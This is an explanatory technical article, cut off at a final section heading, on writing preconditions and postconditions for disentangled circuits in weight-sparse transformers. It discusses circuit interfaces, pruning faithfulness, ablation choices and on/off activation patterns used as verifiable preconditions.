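# Writing preconditions and postconditions over the activations of a disentangled neural-network circuit

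## What a disentangled circuit is and what a contract for it says

A precondition is a statement about the values a piece of a program receives, and a postcondition is a statement about the values it outputs. Together they form a contract under which the outputs satisfy the postcondition whenever the inputs satisfy the precondition. Programmers have reasoned about code this way since at least the 1960s. A neural network is also a program of a kind, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions, but nobody wrote its steps. Each part of a network usually has thousands of connections, too many for a contract about that part to be short enough to read.

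That changed somewhat in 2025, when researchers at OpenAI trained small language models in which a single skill, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, occupies a compact part of the network with few connections to the rest. They call such a part a disentangled circuit. A contract for one states which numbers the circuit is meant to receive and what it must then produce. But nothing in the network distinguishes legitimate numbers from nonsense.

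### Activations, layers and circuits

A neural network takes a list of real numbers and returns another. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes it as a graph in which every node performs one small operation on the numbers it receives and passes on the result. The book's smallest example has an input x, a node that computes 2x + 1, and an output node that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the whole network computes max(0, 2x + 1). Each number that a node produces while the network runs is an activation. The term "activation function" refers instead to the nonlinear operation, here max(0, ·), that keeps the network from reducing to one linear formula. The multipliers, such as the 2 in 2x + 1, are the weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same for every input.

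Language models are almost all transformers. A transformer cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each. From then on it keeps one running vector per token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, layer ℓ makes two updates:

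h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Attention, the first update, moves information between positions. At every token, each attention head computes a short query, key and value vector. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens it can attend to, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to the residual stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), the second update, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score for every possible next token. Since each update is an addition, the last vector equals the first one plus everything the layers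 added, so it makes sense to ask what one head or neuron contributed.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of this computation, made up of nodes and connections that jointly produce a particular behaviour. To find the circuit behind a capability, researchers define the capability by a dataset of prompts that exercise it, and they accept a circuit if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. A circuit therefore already comes with a rough precondition, which is that the prompt resembles those in the dataset. But this condition applies to text rather than to the activations that reach the circuit, and it gives no rule for deciding whether a prompt outside the dataset qualifies.

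### Training a model whose circuits come apart

In an ordinary, dense transformer, most neurons respond to several unrelated things, and the part responsible for even a simple task is large. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this during training. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, most of them with eight layers and 2,048 channels (coordinates) in the residual stream. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, starting from a dense network and gradually tightening the limit. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also zeroed all but the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a component reads or writes. A neuron in such a model can draw on only a few channels of the residual stream, so the model has little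 room to spread one concept over many of them.

To find circuits, they wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens in a snippet of Python. One task is to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. Another is to continue with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string. They then pruned the model for each task. A node is the smallest unit the architecture allows: a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single read from or write to one residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has a switch that is either on or off for all prompts and positions, and an optimiser searches for the setting that keeps the task loss low with as few nodes as possible. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the general training text, which is called mean ablation. The target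 loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86 percent.

At any given task loss, the circuits from the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those from a dense model with comparable loss on the training text. Gao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, ablating only the circuit's few nodes and leaving the rest of the network running, and performance on the task collapsed. This is fairly good evidence that the circuit matters to the task, though *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication, disputes that such circuits match the model's own computation.

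The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP layer turns the embedding of the opening mark into two signals: a "quote detector", which is positive for either kind of mark, and a "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The head therefore attends from the last token to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the last token, where the sign of the copied signal shifts the prediction towards the matching mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes the circuit as sufficient and necessary for the task.

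Disentanglement is a matter of degree. The two neurons and two attention channels central to the quotation circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The corresponding channels for tracking a variable's type have 100 such edges. A compact circuit also doesn't make every weight in the model interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled nonzero MLP weights from one of these sparse code models and looked for a short description of when each weight matters. About 15 percent of the weights had a description that held up reliably on new text, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model.

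Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. They expect models trained this way never to reach the level of the most capable systems, and report trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. One possible workaround is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other, but those results are preliminary. For now, contracts for disentangled circuits apply only to parts of small research models.

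### Triples, contracts and refinement

The notation for contracts comes from Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*. A Hoare triple consists of a precondition, a program and a postcondition, and it makes one claim: if the precondition is true before the program starts, the postcondition is true when it finishes. The usual modern layout puts the two conditions in braces. Here is a triple for a two-line program, which is also Albarghouthi's smallest network written out as code:

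```
{ 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 }
v ← 2x + 1
r ← max(0, v)
{ 1 ≤ r ≤ 3 }
```

We can check the triple by working backwards with Hoare's rule for assignments. Under this rule, whatever must be true of a variable after an assignment must be true beforehand of the expression assigned to it. For r to be at least 1 after the last line, max(0, v) must be at least 1 before it, so v must be at least 1. Substituting 2x + 1 for v gives x ≥ 0. The same steps turn r ≤ 3 into v ≤ 3 and then x ≤ 1. The calculation also shows that no x outside the range from 0 to 1 would satisfy the postcondition, which is not part of the triple. The set of all inputs for which a postcondition holds is called its weakest precondition, because a condition is weaker when it admits more inputs.

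In Hoare's account, a postcondition may mention the inputs as well as the outputs. For example, the postcondition of his division routine requires that the remainder plus the divisor times the quotient equal the original number. A circuit's postcondition can likewise require the output to agree in sign with one of the circuit's inputs. Hoare's triples describe the results only if the program finishes. Circuits don't need this proviso, because a fixed network has no open-ended loops and a single pass always finishes.

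Engineers who assemble large systems from parts use a slightly different object. In *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) had carmakers and aircraft builders in mind, who buy subsystems from many suppliers and need to settle who is responsible for what. Their contract is a pair (A, G). A, the assumption, is the set of behaviours that the surroundings may present, and G, the guarantee, is the set of behaviours the component must stay within. With M for everything the component can do, the component satisfies the contract when

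M ∩ A ⊆ G,

that is, when everything it does under the assumption lies inside the guarantee. For a circuit that computes a function f, M is simply the set of all pairs (a, f(a)) of an input vector and the resulting output. The definition has hardly moved since. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) still defines a valid implementation as one for which A implies G. What separates such a contract from a Hoare triple is mostly that no program appears in it. The contract stands on its own, and any number of different components, including a retrained circuit, may satisfy it.

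Because contracts stand on their own, it is possible to compare them. A supplier who accepts a wider range of inputs and delivers a tighter range of outputs can replace the old supplier without anyone noticing. Formally, contract (A₂, G₂) refines contract (A₁, G₁) if A₂ contains A₁ and G₂ lies within G₁, and then every component that satisfies the refined contract also satisfies the original. Benveniste and colleagues call this relation dominance. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the same definition under the now more common name, refinement. (Both works first add to each guarantee everything that lies outside its assumption, so that two contracts that make the same demands also look the same.) A better contract, in this sense, has a weaker precondition, a stronger postcondition, or both. The two-line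 program shows how far the improvement can go:

| Precondition | Postcondition | True of the program? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | r ≤ 3 | Yes |
| x ≤ 1 | r ≤ 3 | Yes; a refinement of the first row, with a weaker precondition |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 ≤ r ≤ 3 | Yes; a refinement of the first row, with a stronger postcondition |
| x ≤ 1 | 1 ≤ r ≤ 3 | No; x = −5 gives r = 0 |

A contract can include either improvement, but not both. Because the component is fixed, writing its contract largely means making such trade-offs.

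The condition M ∩ A ⊆ G places no demand on behaviour outside A. Benveniste and colleagues make this explicit by writing down the most permissive component that satisfies a contract, which may do anything in G and anything outside A. A program that returns a million whenever x exceeds 1 satisfies the first three rows of the table as well as the original. So when a precondition fails, a reader who knows only the contract can infer nothing about the output, not even that it is wrong. In ordinary software, a bad input often causes a crash or an error message, but a circuit that receives a bad vector multiplies and adds as usual and outputs a number with no visible sign of the problem.

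### True contracts and useful ones

Under Hoare's rules of consequence, a true triple stays true if one strengthens its precondition or weakens its postcondition. These same changes make a contract less useful. Anyone with a false contract can repair it by narrowing the precondition until no counterexamples remain, and the logic allows the narrowing to continue until no inputs remain. In the extreme case, the assumption admits no inputs and the guarantee allows everything, so every component satisfies the contract. Mazo, Compton and colleagues (2024), in *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures*, call a contract that no surroundings can meet "incompatible".

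In ordinary programming, a variable's type excludes most unsuitable values before any contract applies. A Boolean can only be true or false, and an array index must be a whole number. Hoare's division routine has the precondition "true", which restricts nothing, but it relies on his stated assumption that every variable is a nonnegative whole number. When neural networks are verified, their inputs usually have some meaning outside the network. Albarghouthi quotes a contract for an aircraft collision-avoidance network whose precondition requires the intruder to be at least 55,947 feet away, and an aircraft expert can argue about whether that distance is right.

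Nobody has comparable intuitions about channel 460, which carries the quote type in the quotation circuit. Its activation has no unit, and the formula the circuit computes accepts any real vector. Gao and colleagues' models rescale the residual stream before each read to a length of about the square root of 2,048, so no single coordinate can go much above 45. This narrows the possible vectors only a little, and it does not separate those that stand for a double quotation mark from the vast majority that stand for nothing.

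A simplified version of the quotation circuit, with invented numbers, shows what goes wrong at both extremes. Let c be the classifier's activation at the opening mark, and let s be how much the circuit raises the score of a closing double mark relative to a closing single mark. Suppose that s = 2c. The postcondition is that s has the same sign as c and an absolute value of at least 1, which means the circuit picks the matching mark with some margin.

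A contract is true of every circuit if no activations can satisfy its precondition. For example, a precondition that requires both c ≥ 0.5 and c ≤ −0.5 makes the contract true even of a circuit with s = −2c, which picks the wrong mark every time. A less obvious case is a precondition that requires c ≥ 0.5 and a value of −1 for the quote detector at the same token. Many real vectors satisfy it, so a search of the formula for contradictions will find none. But if the detector is positive at every quotation mark, no prompt produces such activations, and the contract doesn't constrain the circuit's behavior on any prompt.

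If the precondition instead admits every real number, the contract becomes false, because c = 0.1 gives s = 0.2, well below the margin. This one counterexample is enough, even if no prompt ever produces c = 0.1. Albarghouthi makes the same point about images, writing that a specification requiring two image classifiers to agree on every possible input is "highly unlikely" to hold, and that most possible inputs are meaningless noise that nobody needs to classify. Some guarantees do hold under an unrestricted precondition, but they tend to be weak. For example, the two-line program guarantees r ≥ 0 for every x, which is of little help to anyone who needs r between 1 and 3.

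The toy circuit has a good precondition between these extremes, which is that c is at least 0.5 in size, with either sign. It makes the contract true, and if real prompts produce values of c near 3 and −3, it also covers every case that matters. A precondition's coverage is the share of the inputs of interest that satisfy it, and a contract whose coverage is close to zero is vacuous however rigorous its proof. A contract can also be vacuous because its postcondition rules out almost nothing. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a similar problem when they scored descriptions of individual weights by how much of each weight's effect they recovered. The description "always" gets a perfect score on that measure but conveys nothing about the weight. They had to add a second score that penalises breadth, and reject any description that applied to more than half of the positions in the text.

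The weakest precondition is true by construction, and no true contract with the same postcondition can admit more inputs. It is enough for the toy circuit, where it is a short inequality in c. For a real circuit, whose attention head averages over as many as 256 positions, the weakest precondition may have no description much shorter than "the inputs on which the circuit gives the right output". One would then have to run the circuit and look at the output to learn whether a given vector satisfies the precondition.

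## Listing everything the circuit reads and writes

A precondition restricts only the quantities it mentions. If the contract omits a number that affects the circuit's output, that number can take any value and break the guarantee, however tightly the others are restricted. The first step in writing a contract is therefore to list the circuit's interface, which is every quantity the circuit reads from or writes to the rest of the network. A circuit diagram is a poor substitute for this list because researchers draw diagrams to explain a mechanism and leave out what doesn't help the explanation.

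### The quotation circuit, connection by connection

The circuit for closing quotations in Gao and colleagues' model starts from two tokens, `("` and `('`. In the first MLP layer, neuron 863 responds to double marks and neuron 2790 to single marks. Both neurons raise residual channel 985, the quote detector, and they push channel 460, the quote type classifier, in opposite directions. Ten layers later, attention head 82 reads channel 985 through one key channel and channel 460 through one value channel, and writes the result to channel 83 at the last token.

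The published total of 12 nodes and 9 edges fits this layout. Its MLP layer has two reads, two neurons and two writes, and its attention layer has two reads, a query, a key, a value and one write. Each neuron reads one channel and writes to two, which makes six edges, and the key, the value and the head's output add one edge each.

Let dᵢ and cᵢ be the numbers that the head reads from channels 985 and 460 at token i. Apart from constant biases, the circuit makes the head write

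w · Σᵢ aᵢcᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(g·dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(g·dⱼ).

The aᵢ are the attention weights, and the constants g and w combine the network's weights along the path. When all the attention falls on the opening mark, this formula roughly reduces to the toy circuit s = 2c.

The constant g also contains the head's query, which could vary from prompt to prompt. Gao and colleagues replaced the query with a constant on all of the training text, and the loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, about a sixth of the rise from zeroing. This small rise is a good reason to leave the query out of an explanation, but an exact contract still needs either the query or a bound on how far it can differ from the constant.

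### Inputs missing from the diagram

Even in the formula above, the circuit reads two numbers at every token, not just at the opening mark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that g·d is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at every other token. In a prompt of 20 tokens, the mark gets about 96 percent of the attention. In a prompt of 256 tokens, the longest that most of these models accept, it gets 61 percent, because the small terms from the other 255 tokens add up. If the prompt also contains an earlier opening mark of the other type, with the same score and the opposite value of c, the two contributions cancel and the head writes zero. A precondition on c at one token excludes neither case, so the precondition must also limit the length of the prompt and the detector's value at all the other tokens.

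The numbers dᵢ and cᵢ also have hidden inputs. Before head 82 reads channel 985, the ten earlier layers make 20 updates to the residual stream, any of which may add something to that channel. The diagram shows only one of these updates. The list of edges doesn't include the others either, because an edge is a nonzero weight and adding to the residual stream involves no weight.

Gao and colleagues found a case of this in another circuit, which counts brackets. Two successive attention layers write to its channel 1249, and the second mostly amplifies what the first wrote. Zeroing the second layer's contribution raised the loss on general text by 0.004 nats per token, while replacing it with a multiple of the first layer's contribution plus a constant raised the loss by only 0.0007. To simplify the description, they dropped the second layer and scaled up the first to compensate. This is reasonable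 in an explanation, but a contract proved for the simplified version would apply to a larger activation than the first layer actually writes.

The circuit doesn't use 32 of the 41 edges around its two neurons and two attention channels. Some of these exist because the training rule avoids leaving any neuron or attention channel with fewer than four nonzero weights. The unused edges are still live connections. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the four input weights of neuron 863 and found that they matter in different contexts. For example, one matters inside strings assigned with an equals sign, and another around the colons of dictionaries. These inputs may be inactive on prompts from the quotation task, but nothing in the architecture keeps them inactive elsewhere.

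Every channel is an input to the circuit, because normalisation, the rescaling before each read, divides by the root mean square of all 2,048 channels at a token. If unrelated parts of the network write enough to double that root mean square at every token, d and c both halve, even though channels 985 and 460 are unchanged. In the invented 20-token prompt, the mark's share of attention then drops from 96 to 51 percent. The value being copied also halves, so the head writes only about a quarter of what it wrote before.

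A similar dependence comes from the rule that zeroes all but the largest quarter of the activations at each read and write. A value of 0.4 might be kept on one prompt but zeroed on another, where more of the activations are larger.

Some of these inputs need no separate entries if the contract starts later, at the dᵢ and cᵢ themselves, measured after normalisation and the cut-off. Those numbers already include the whole effect of the scale, the competing channels and the other 19 updates on the head's two reads. However, the two MLP neurons then fall outside the contract and need one of their own. What the contract must list also depends on where it ends. A guarantee about what the head writes to channel 83 needs nothing further, but a guarantee about the predicted token has to include everything else that reaches the final scores. In Gao and colleagues' models, this includes a table with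 an entry for every pair of tokens, from which the model adds the last token's row to the scores.

Removing normalisation from the model also shortens the list. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that a linear map can replace LayerNorm, a common form of normalisation, in every GPT-2 model without a substantial loss of performance. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed it from a modified model of GPT-2's size, which raised the model's loss by 0.0087. Both procedures train the model further, so a contract written afterwards applies to the altered model.

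### The circuit alone and the circuit in place

There are two different things that a contract for a circuit could describe. One is the pruned circuit, in which every other node has a fixed value. The other is the same set of components inside the full network, where everything else varies with the text. Write a for the activations that the diagram shows as inputs, u for everything else that reaches the circuit, and f(a, u) for the output. If pruning fixes u at the constants μ, the contracts for the two objects are:

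- Circuit alone: for every a in A, f(a, μ) is in G.
- Circuit in place: for every a in A, and every u that can occur together with a, f(a, u) is in G.

A contract that holds for the circuit alone can fail in the full network because it covers only one value of u. Suppose another component of the toy circuit's network adds u to the classifier's channel, so that s = 2(c + u), and u averages zero over the training text. With u fixed at zero, the precondition that c is at least 0.5 in size guarantees the right mark with a margin of 1. In the full network, c = 0.5 and u = −0.8 give s = −0.6, which favours the wrong mark. A contract can also hold in the full network but fail for the circuit alone. If u is always either 1 or −1, it never equals its average of zero, so a contract that holds for both values may not hold at zero.

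For the quotation circuit, the two versions differ in at least these places:

| Quantity | Circuit alone | Circuit in the full network |
|---|---|---|
| Other writes to channels 985 and 460 | Fixed averages | Vary with the text |
| Normalisation scale | Computed from a mostly constant residual stream | Computed from the full residual stream |
| Other query and key channels of head 82 | Fixed averages | Vary with the text |
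| Cut-off for small activations | Depends on the pruned model's activations | Depends on the full model's activations |
| Scale and shift of the final scores | Fitted after pruning | Absent |

The last row, which is easy to miss, is the multiplier and offset that Gao and colleagues fit to the final scores because pruned models tend to be badly calibrated. They write that it is unclear whether doing so is principled in general.

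Researchers also choose the constants μ differently. Gao and colleagues use each node's average over the general training text, and others use zero. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, average over the prompts used to extract the circuit, and note that circuit scores can be sensitive to this choice. Their method splits the weight matrices of an existing dense model into pairs of sparse ones, and they tried it on models with up to 27 billion parameters. The circuits belong to the factored copy, which only approximates the original. The same list of nodes computes a different function with each choice of constants, so a contract for the circuit alone has to include them. Somani treats the ablation rule as part of the claim, along with the set of prompts, the tokens under comparison and the point at which perturbations enter.

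Other components of the full network may also do what the circuit does. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model with at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a token, using children's stories as training data. For a prompt about a hungry boy looking for something to do, the word "eat" kept 95 percent of its original probability when they zeroed all but 11 neurons. When they zeroed only those 11, "eat" kept a fifth of its original probability. A contract for the 11 neurons would not cover that remaining probability.

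The rest of the network can also react to the circuit. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads copy a name to the output, and when researchers ablate them, backup heads contribute more. Some of this increase could be an artefact, since ablation shrinks the residual stream and normalisation then enlarges the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this by holding the normalisation scales at their original values, and the backup heads kept 81 percent of their increase. So u partly depends on what the circuit does, and a range for u measured while the circuit works normally may be wrong when it doesn't.

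### What pruning can invent

All this matters more if pruning sometimes alters the model's own computation instead of only removing the clutter around it. The February 2026 replication that disputes Gao and colleagues' circuits gives good reasons to suspect that it does. The replication used dense and weight-sparse transformers trained on short, simple stories and pruned for three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and choosing between a full stop and a question mark. The original finding mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks, but only two of them did on the punctuation task, and the difference there was smaller.

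The author then changed the first task into nonsense, making the right answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. No sensible model of English stories computes this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05, or better than 95 percent accuracy. The real task took about 10 nodes at a similar loss. The threefold difference is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few. An optimiser that can choose which of thousands of nodes to switch off can build a rule from the ones that remain, and a contract proved for such a circuit would be correct but would not describe the model's own computation.

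Circuits for the real tasks had problems as well. In the full model, one attention head attends from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit for "he" and "she" uses this head without any query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit works only because its value nodes are close to zero except at names. Pruning also changed what some nodes respond to. One responds negatively to female names in the pruned model and positively to male names in the original. Another separates questions from statements after pruning, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence was a question. A precondition based on that node's behaviour in the pruned circuit ("negative on questions, near zero otherwise") would describe values that the full network doesn't produce.

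The two-name task shows how this affects behaviour outside the pruning data. The prompts have the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the right continuation is the pronoun for the first name. All the prompts used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by reading the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model doesn't rely on this shortcut, since it was right on 89 percent of mixed-gender prompts and 81 percent of same-gender prompts. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starting points and data orders, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits succeeded on mixed-gender prompts but gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, which means they had found only the shortcut.

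Normalisation was part of the explanation. Pruning makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalisation enlarges what remains, and a few nodes that each contribute a little towards the right answer can then be enough. When the author forced the pruned model to use the full model's scales, circuits at the same loss became much larger. Circuits found with fixed scales did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. The author suspects that unlucky hyperparameters may explain the difference, because all 100 runs for a given model shared one tuned set.

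The author concludes only that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and takes no position on whether weight-sparse training is promising. The experiments are also limited because they set ablated nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues use averages. The author thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 more nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. The quotation circuit also has support that the nonsense circuit lacks. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of its nodes by intervening by hand, and looked at one node, the head's write to channel 83, across the whole training distribution. It is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. They chose this node because it looked unusually clean, but the drawn circuit doesn't fully explain it. With a constant query, the head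 would keep attending to the opening mark after the string has closed, so some input missing from the drawing presumably brings the signal back to zero.

Gao and colleagues also described a stricter test than the one they used, in which the circuit must keep working when each node outside it takes any value that the node has on real text, rather than its average. They found this test much harder to satisfy. They argue that using averages is acceptable because moving a network into an unnatural state should hurt performance far more often than it helps. The replication weakens this argument, since an optimiser selects for the unusual cases in which an unnatural state helps.

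A researcher who works on splitting networks into components made a related point in reply to the replication. Someone who ablates many nodes at once can choose them so that their errors cancel and leave almost any desired result. The researcher proposed ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead, or subsets that an adversary picks to do the most damage. The adversary must be restricted, for example to one choice for a whole batch of prompts, or it will exploit random noise and break faithful circuits too. This proposal is close to the contract for the circuit in place, which requires the guarantee to hold for every u and not only μ. A verifier can sometimes cover a whole range of values at once, rather than the sample of cases that random subsets test.

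### Sparse vision models

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found several of the same problems in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from dense models after training, then looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes. Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning that they split more cleanly into groups, but it also made the circuits slightly larger. A circuit in the dense model contains 15 percent of its 74,160 nodes, or about 11,000, compared with 12 in the quotation circuit. Zhang suggests that training can organise a computation around sparsity in a way that later pruning can't, but did not test vision models trained to be sparse from the start.

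The size of such circuits also depends heavily on the extraction method. For dense vision transformers, *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports circuits that reach near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10 percent of the edges and are about ten times sparser than those the best competing method finds at similar accuracy.

Zhang's version of the nonsense task asked a circuit to assign images of one class to an unrelated class. With 19 percent of the dense model's nodes, circuits did this correctly on 92.9 percent of new images. Randomly assigned labels, which follow no rule, gave 52.5 percent, so the circuits hadn't simply memorised their data. Fixing the normalisation scales cost circuits trained on the correct labels 22.6 percentage points of accuracy in the dense model. Zhang responded with two changes. Circuits now have to reproduce the model's own decisions, mistakes included, which removes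 the reward for inventing a better rule. And each normalisation divides by the full model's scale or the pruned model's, whichever is larger, so that pruning can't amplify anything. (Using the full model's scale throughout made training unstable, and nine circuits collapsed to no nodes at all.)

The second change affects the interface, because a circuit under this rule takes a scale from the full model at every normalisation step. Zhang says such circuits "are not standalone subnetworks", so a contract for one has to list those scales among its inputs.

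Even with the images in the same order, two extractions from the same model produced circuits of similar size that shared only 65 percent of their combined nodes. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this circuit non-uniqueness, meaning that two different circuits in one model both preserve its performance on a task to within the same tolerance. "The circuit for closing quotations" may therefore refer to more than one circuit. A contract should list its circuit's nodes and edges individually, and a second circuit for the same task needs its own contract.

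### Whether a weight means the same thing everywhere

A contract for the circuit in place has to hold on text unrelated to the task. It would be much easier to write if each connection had one role throughout the training distribution. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe weights without first choosing a task, so their results bear on this. In the sparse story model from the replication, 9.6 percent of the sampled nonzero weights had a short description that held up reliably on new text, compared with 1.5 percent in a dense model of the same architecture. This comparison is cleaner than the one between the sparse code model and Pythia-70m, which differ in much besides sparsity. A conference abstract of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives much higher figures, 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. These match the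 rates for a single check on new text, before Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim repeated it on ten further samples and kept only the weights that passed reliably.

Sparsity helps, but under the strict test most nonzero weights still lack a reliable short description. Some of the failures may be due to the descriptions themselves, which are short programs that check a token and its near neighbours. For one weight in the quotation circuit, the best program that used only the current token scored −0.98, where 0.75 is a pass. The score rose to 0.83 once programs could look back up to eight tokens. The weight makes a closing mark less likely while a string is still open, which can't be determined from a single token. Even a good description of this kind covers only when a weight matters, not what it computes, so it can be used to name an activation but doesn't provide the range of values that a precondition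 needs.

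## Choosing how to describe the admissible activations

Once an analyst knows which numbers enter the circuit, the precondition must specify which of their values are allowed. It could require certain activations to be positive, give each activation a range, or restrict how several activations vary together. More complex descriptions can match the network's real activations more closely, but they are harder to read, and a verifier (a program that proves a property for every point in a continuous region) may not be able to use them.

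### Reachable, observed and intended activations

The phrase "normal activations" can refer to three different sets. The reachable set contains every activation vector that some permitted network input can produce. For a code model that accepts up to 256 tokens, this includes vectors from random token strings as well as from working programs. The observed set contains the vectors recorded on a particular dataset. If the dataset has only permitted inputs, the observed set is a subset of the reachable set, usually a tiny one. The intended set contains the vectors for which the analyst's interpretation of the activations is correct. For example, Gao and colleagues interpret the sign of channel 460 as the type of quotation mark, so the intended set contains the vectors for which the sign does match the type.

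The intended set can exclude vectors that are in the reachable and observed sets, and it can include vectors that are in neither. Suppose an apostrophe in a comment activates the quote detector. The resulting vector is reachable, and it will be in the observed set if the dataset contains such comments, but it isn't in the intended set because no string is open. Conversely, an analyst would probably still read c = 10 as a double mark even if no prompt raises c above 4.

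Researchers measure coverage on recorded data, so it describes the observed set. Whether any prompt can satisfy a precondition depends on the reachable set. If the precondition extends beyond the intended set, a true contract may not mean what its author thinks. For example, the guarantee "the output has the same sign as c" could also hold for the apostrophe, but there it wouldn't mean "the circuit closes the string correctly".

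### On/off patterns

Perhaps the simplest way to describe an activation is to say whether it is zero. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, built preconditions from this alone. Their networks use the ReLU activation function, max(0, ·), so every neuron's output is either positive (on) or zero (off). A decision pattern marks some neurons as on or off and leaves the others free. If every input that fits the pattern gives an output with a desired property, the pattern is a precondition for that property. They prefer minimal patterns, which would no longer guarantee the property if any marked neuron were freed, because a pattern with fewer restrictions covers more inputs.

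Their running example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and a score for each of two classes:

```
p₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)           p₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
q₁ = max(0, 0.5p₁ − 0.2p₂)     q₂ = max(0, −0.5p₁ + 0.1p₂)
y₁ = q₁ − q₂                   y₂ = q₂ − q₁
```

The input (1, −1) gives p = (2, 0), then q = (1, 0), then the scores 1 and −1, so class 1 has the higher score. The pattern "p₁ on, p₂ off" holds exactly when x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. For any such input, q₁ equals 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, and q₂ is zero. Class 1 therefore has the higher score everywhere in the region, so the pattern is a precondition for that outcome.

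This region is a wedge between two lines, and it is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Gopinath and colleagues prove that the region is convex for every pattern that marks all the neurons feeding into each neuron it marks. Once the on/off status of the earlier neurons is fixed, the input to each later neuron is a linear formula in the network's inputs. Each mark then adds one linear inequality, and a set of points defined by linear inequalities is always convex.

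A pattern at a single layer doesn't specify which neurons in earlier layers are on or off. The pattern is convex in the space of that layer's values, since "positive" and "zero" are both convex conditions. In the input space, however, it splits into one convex piece for each possible combination of on and off neurons in the earlier layers, and the union of these pieces need not be convex. For example, the pattern "q₁ off, q₂ off", on which the two classes tie at zero, holds at (−1, 0), where p₁ and p₂ are both off, and at (2, 1), where both are on. It fails at the midpoint of these two inputs, (0.5, 0.5), where p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1, which makes q₂ equal to 0.1. The inputs that fit the pattern form two wedges that meet only at the origin.

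With k earlier neurons there are up to 2ᵏ pieces, although many of them are empty. Gopinath and colleagues had this problem with a collision-avoidance network for drones, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. One pattern at the fifth layer held on 109,417 of their 384,221 inputs. They split it into convex pieces of the input space and proved 3,600 of them separately, at about a minute each, but these pieces covered only 5,532 inputs. A contract for a circuit avoids most of this work, because the circuit starts at an inner layer and the verifier needs only the one convex region there. Finding which prompts satisfy the precondition still requires working through the pieces.

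On/off patterns take very little computation to check while the network runs, and verifiers handle them well. Gopinath and colleagues needed only to modify Reluplex, an existing verifier for ReLU networks, so that it could restrict neurons in the middle of the network. The unwanted points these patterns admit are activations of the wrong size, because "on" covers both 0.001 and 1,000. In the toy quotation circuit with s = 2c, requiring c to be positive guarantees that the circuit favours the double mark, but doesn't guarantee a margin of 1.

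### Features that carry information in their size

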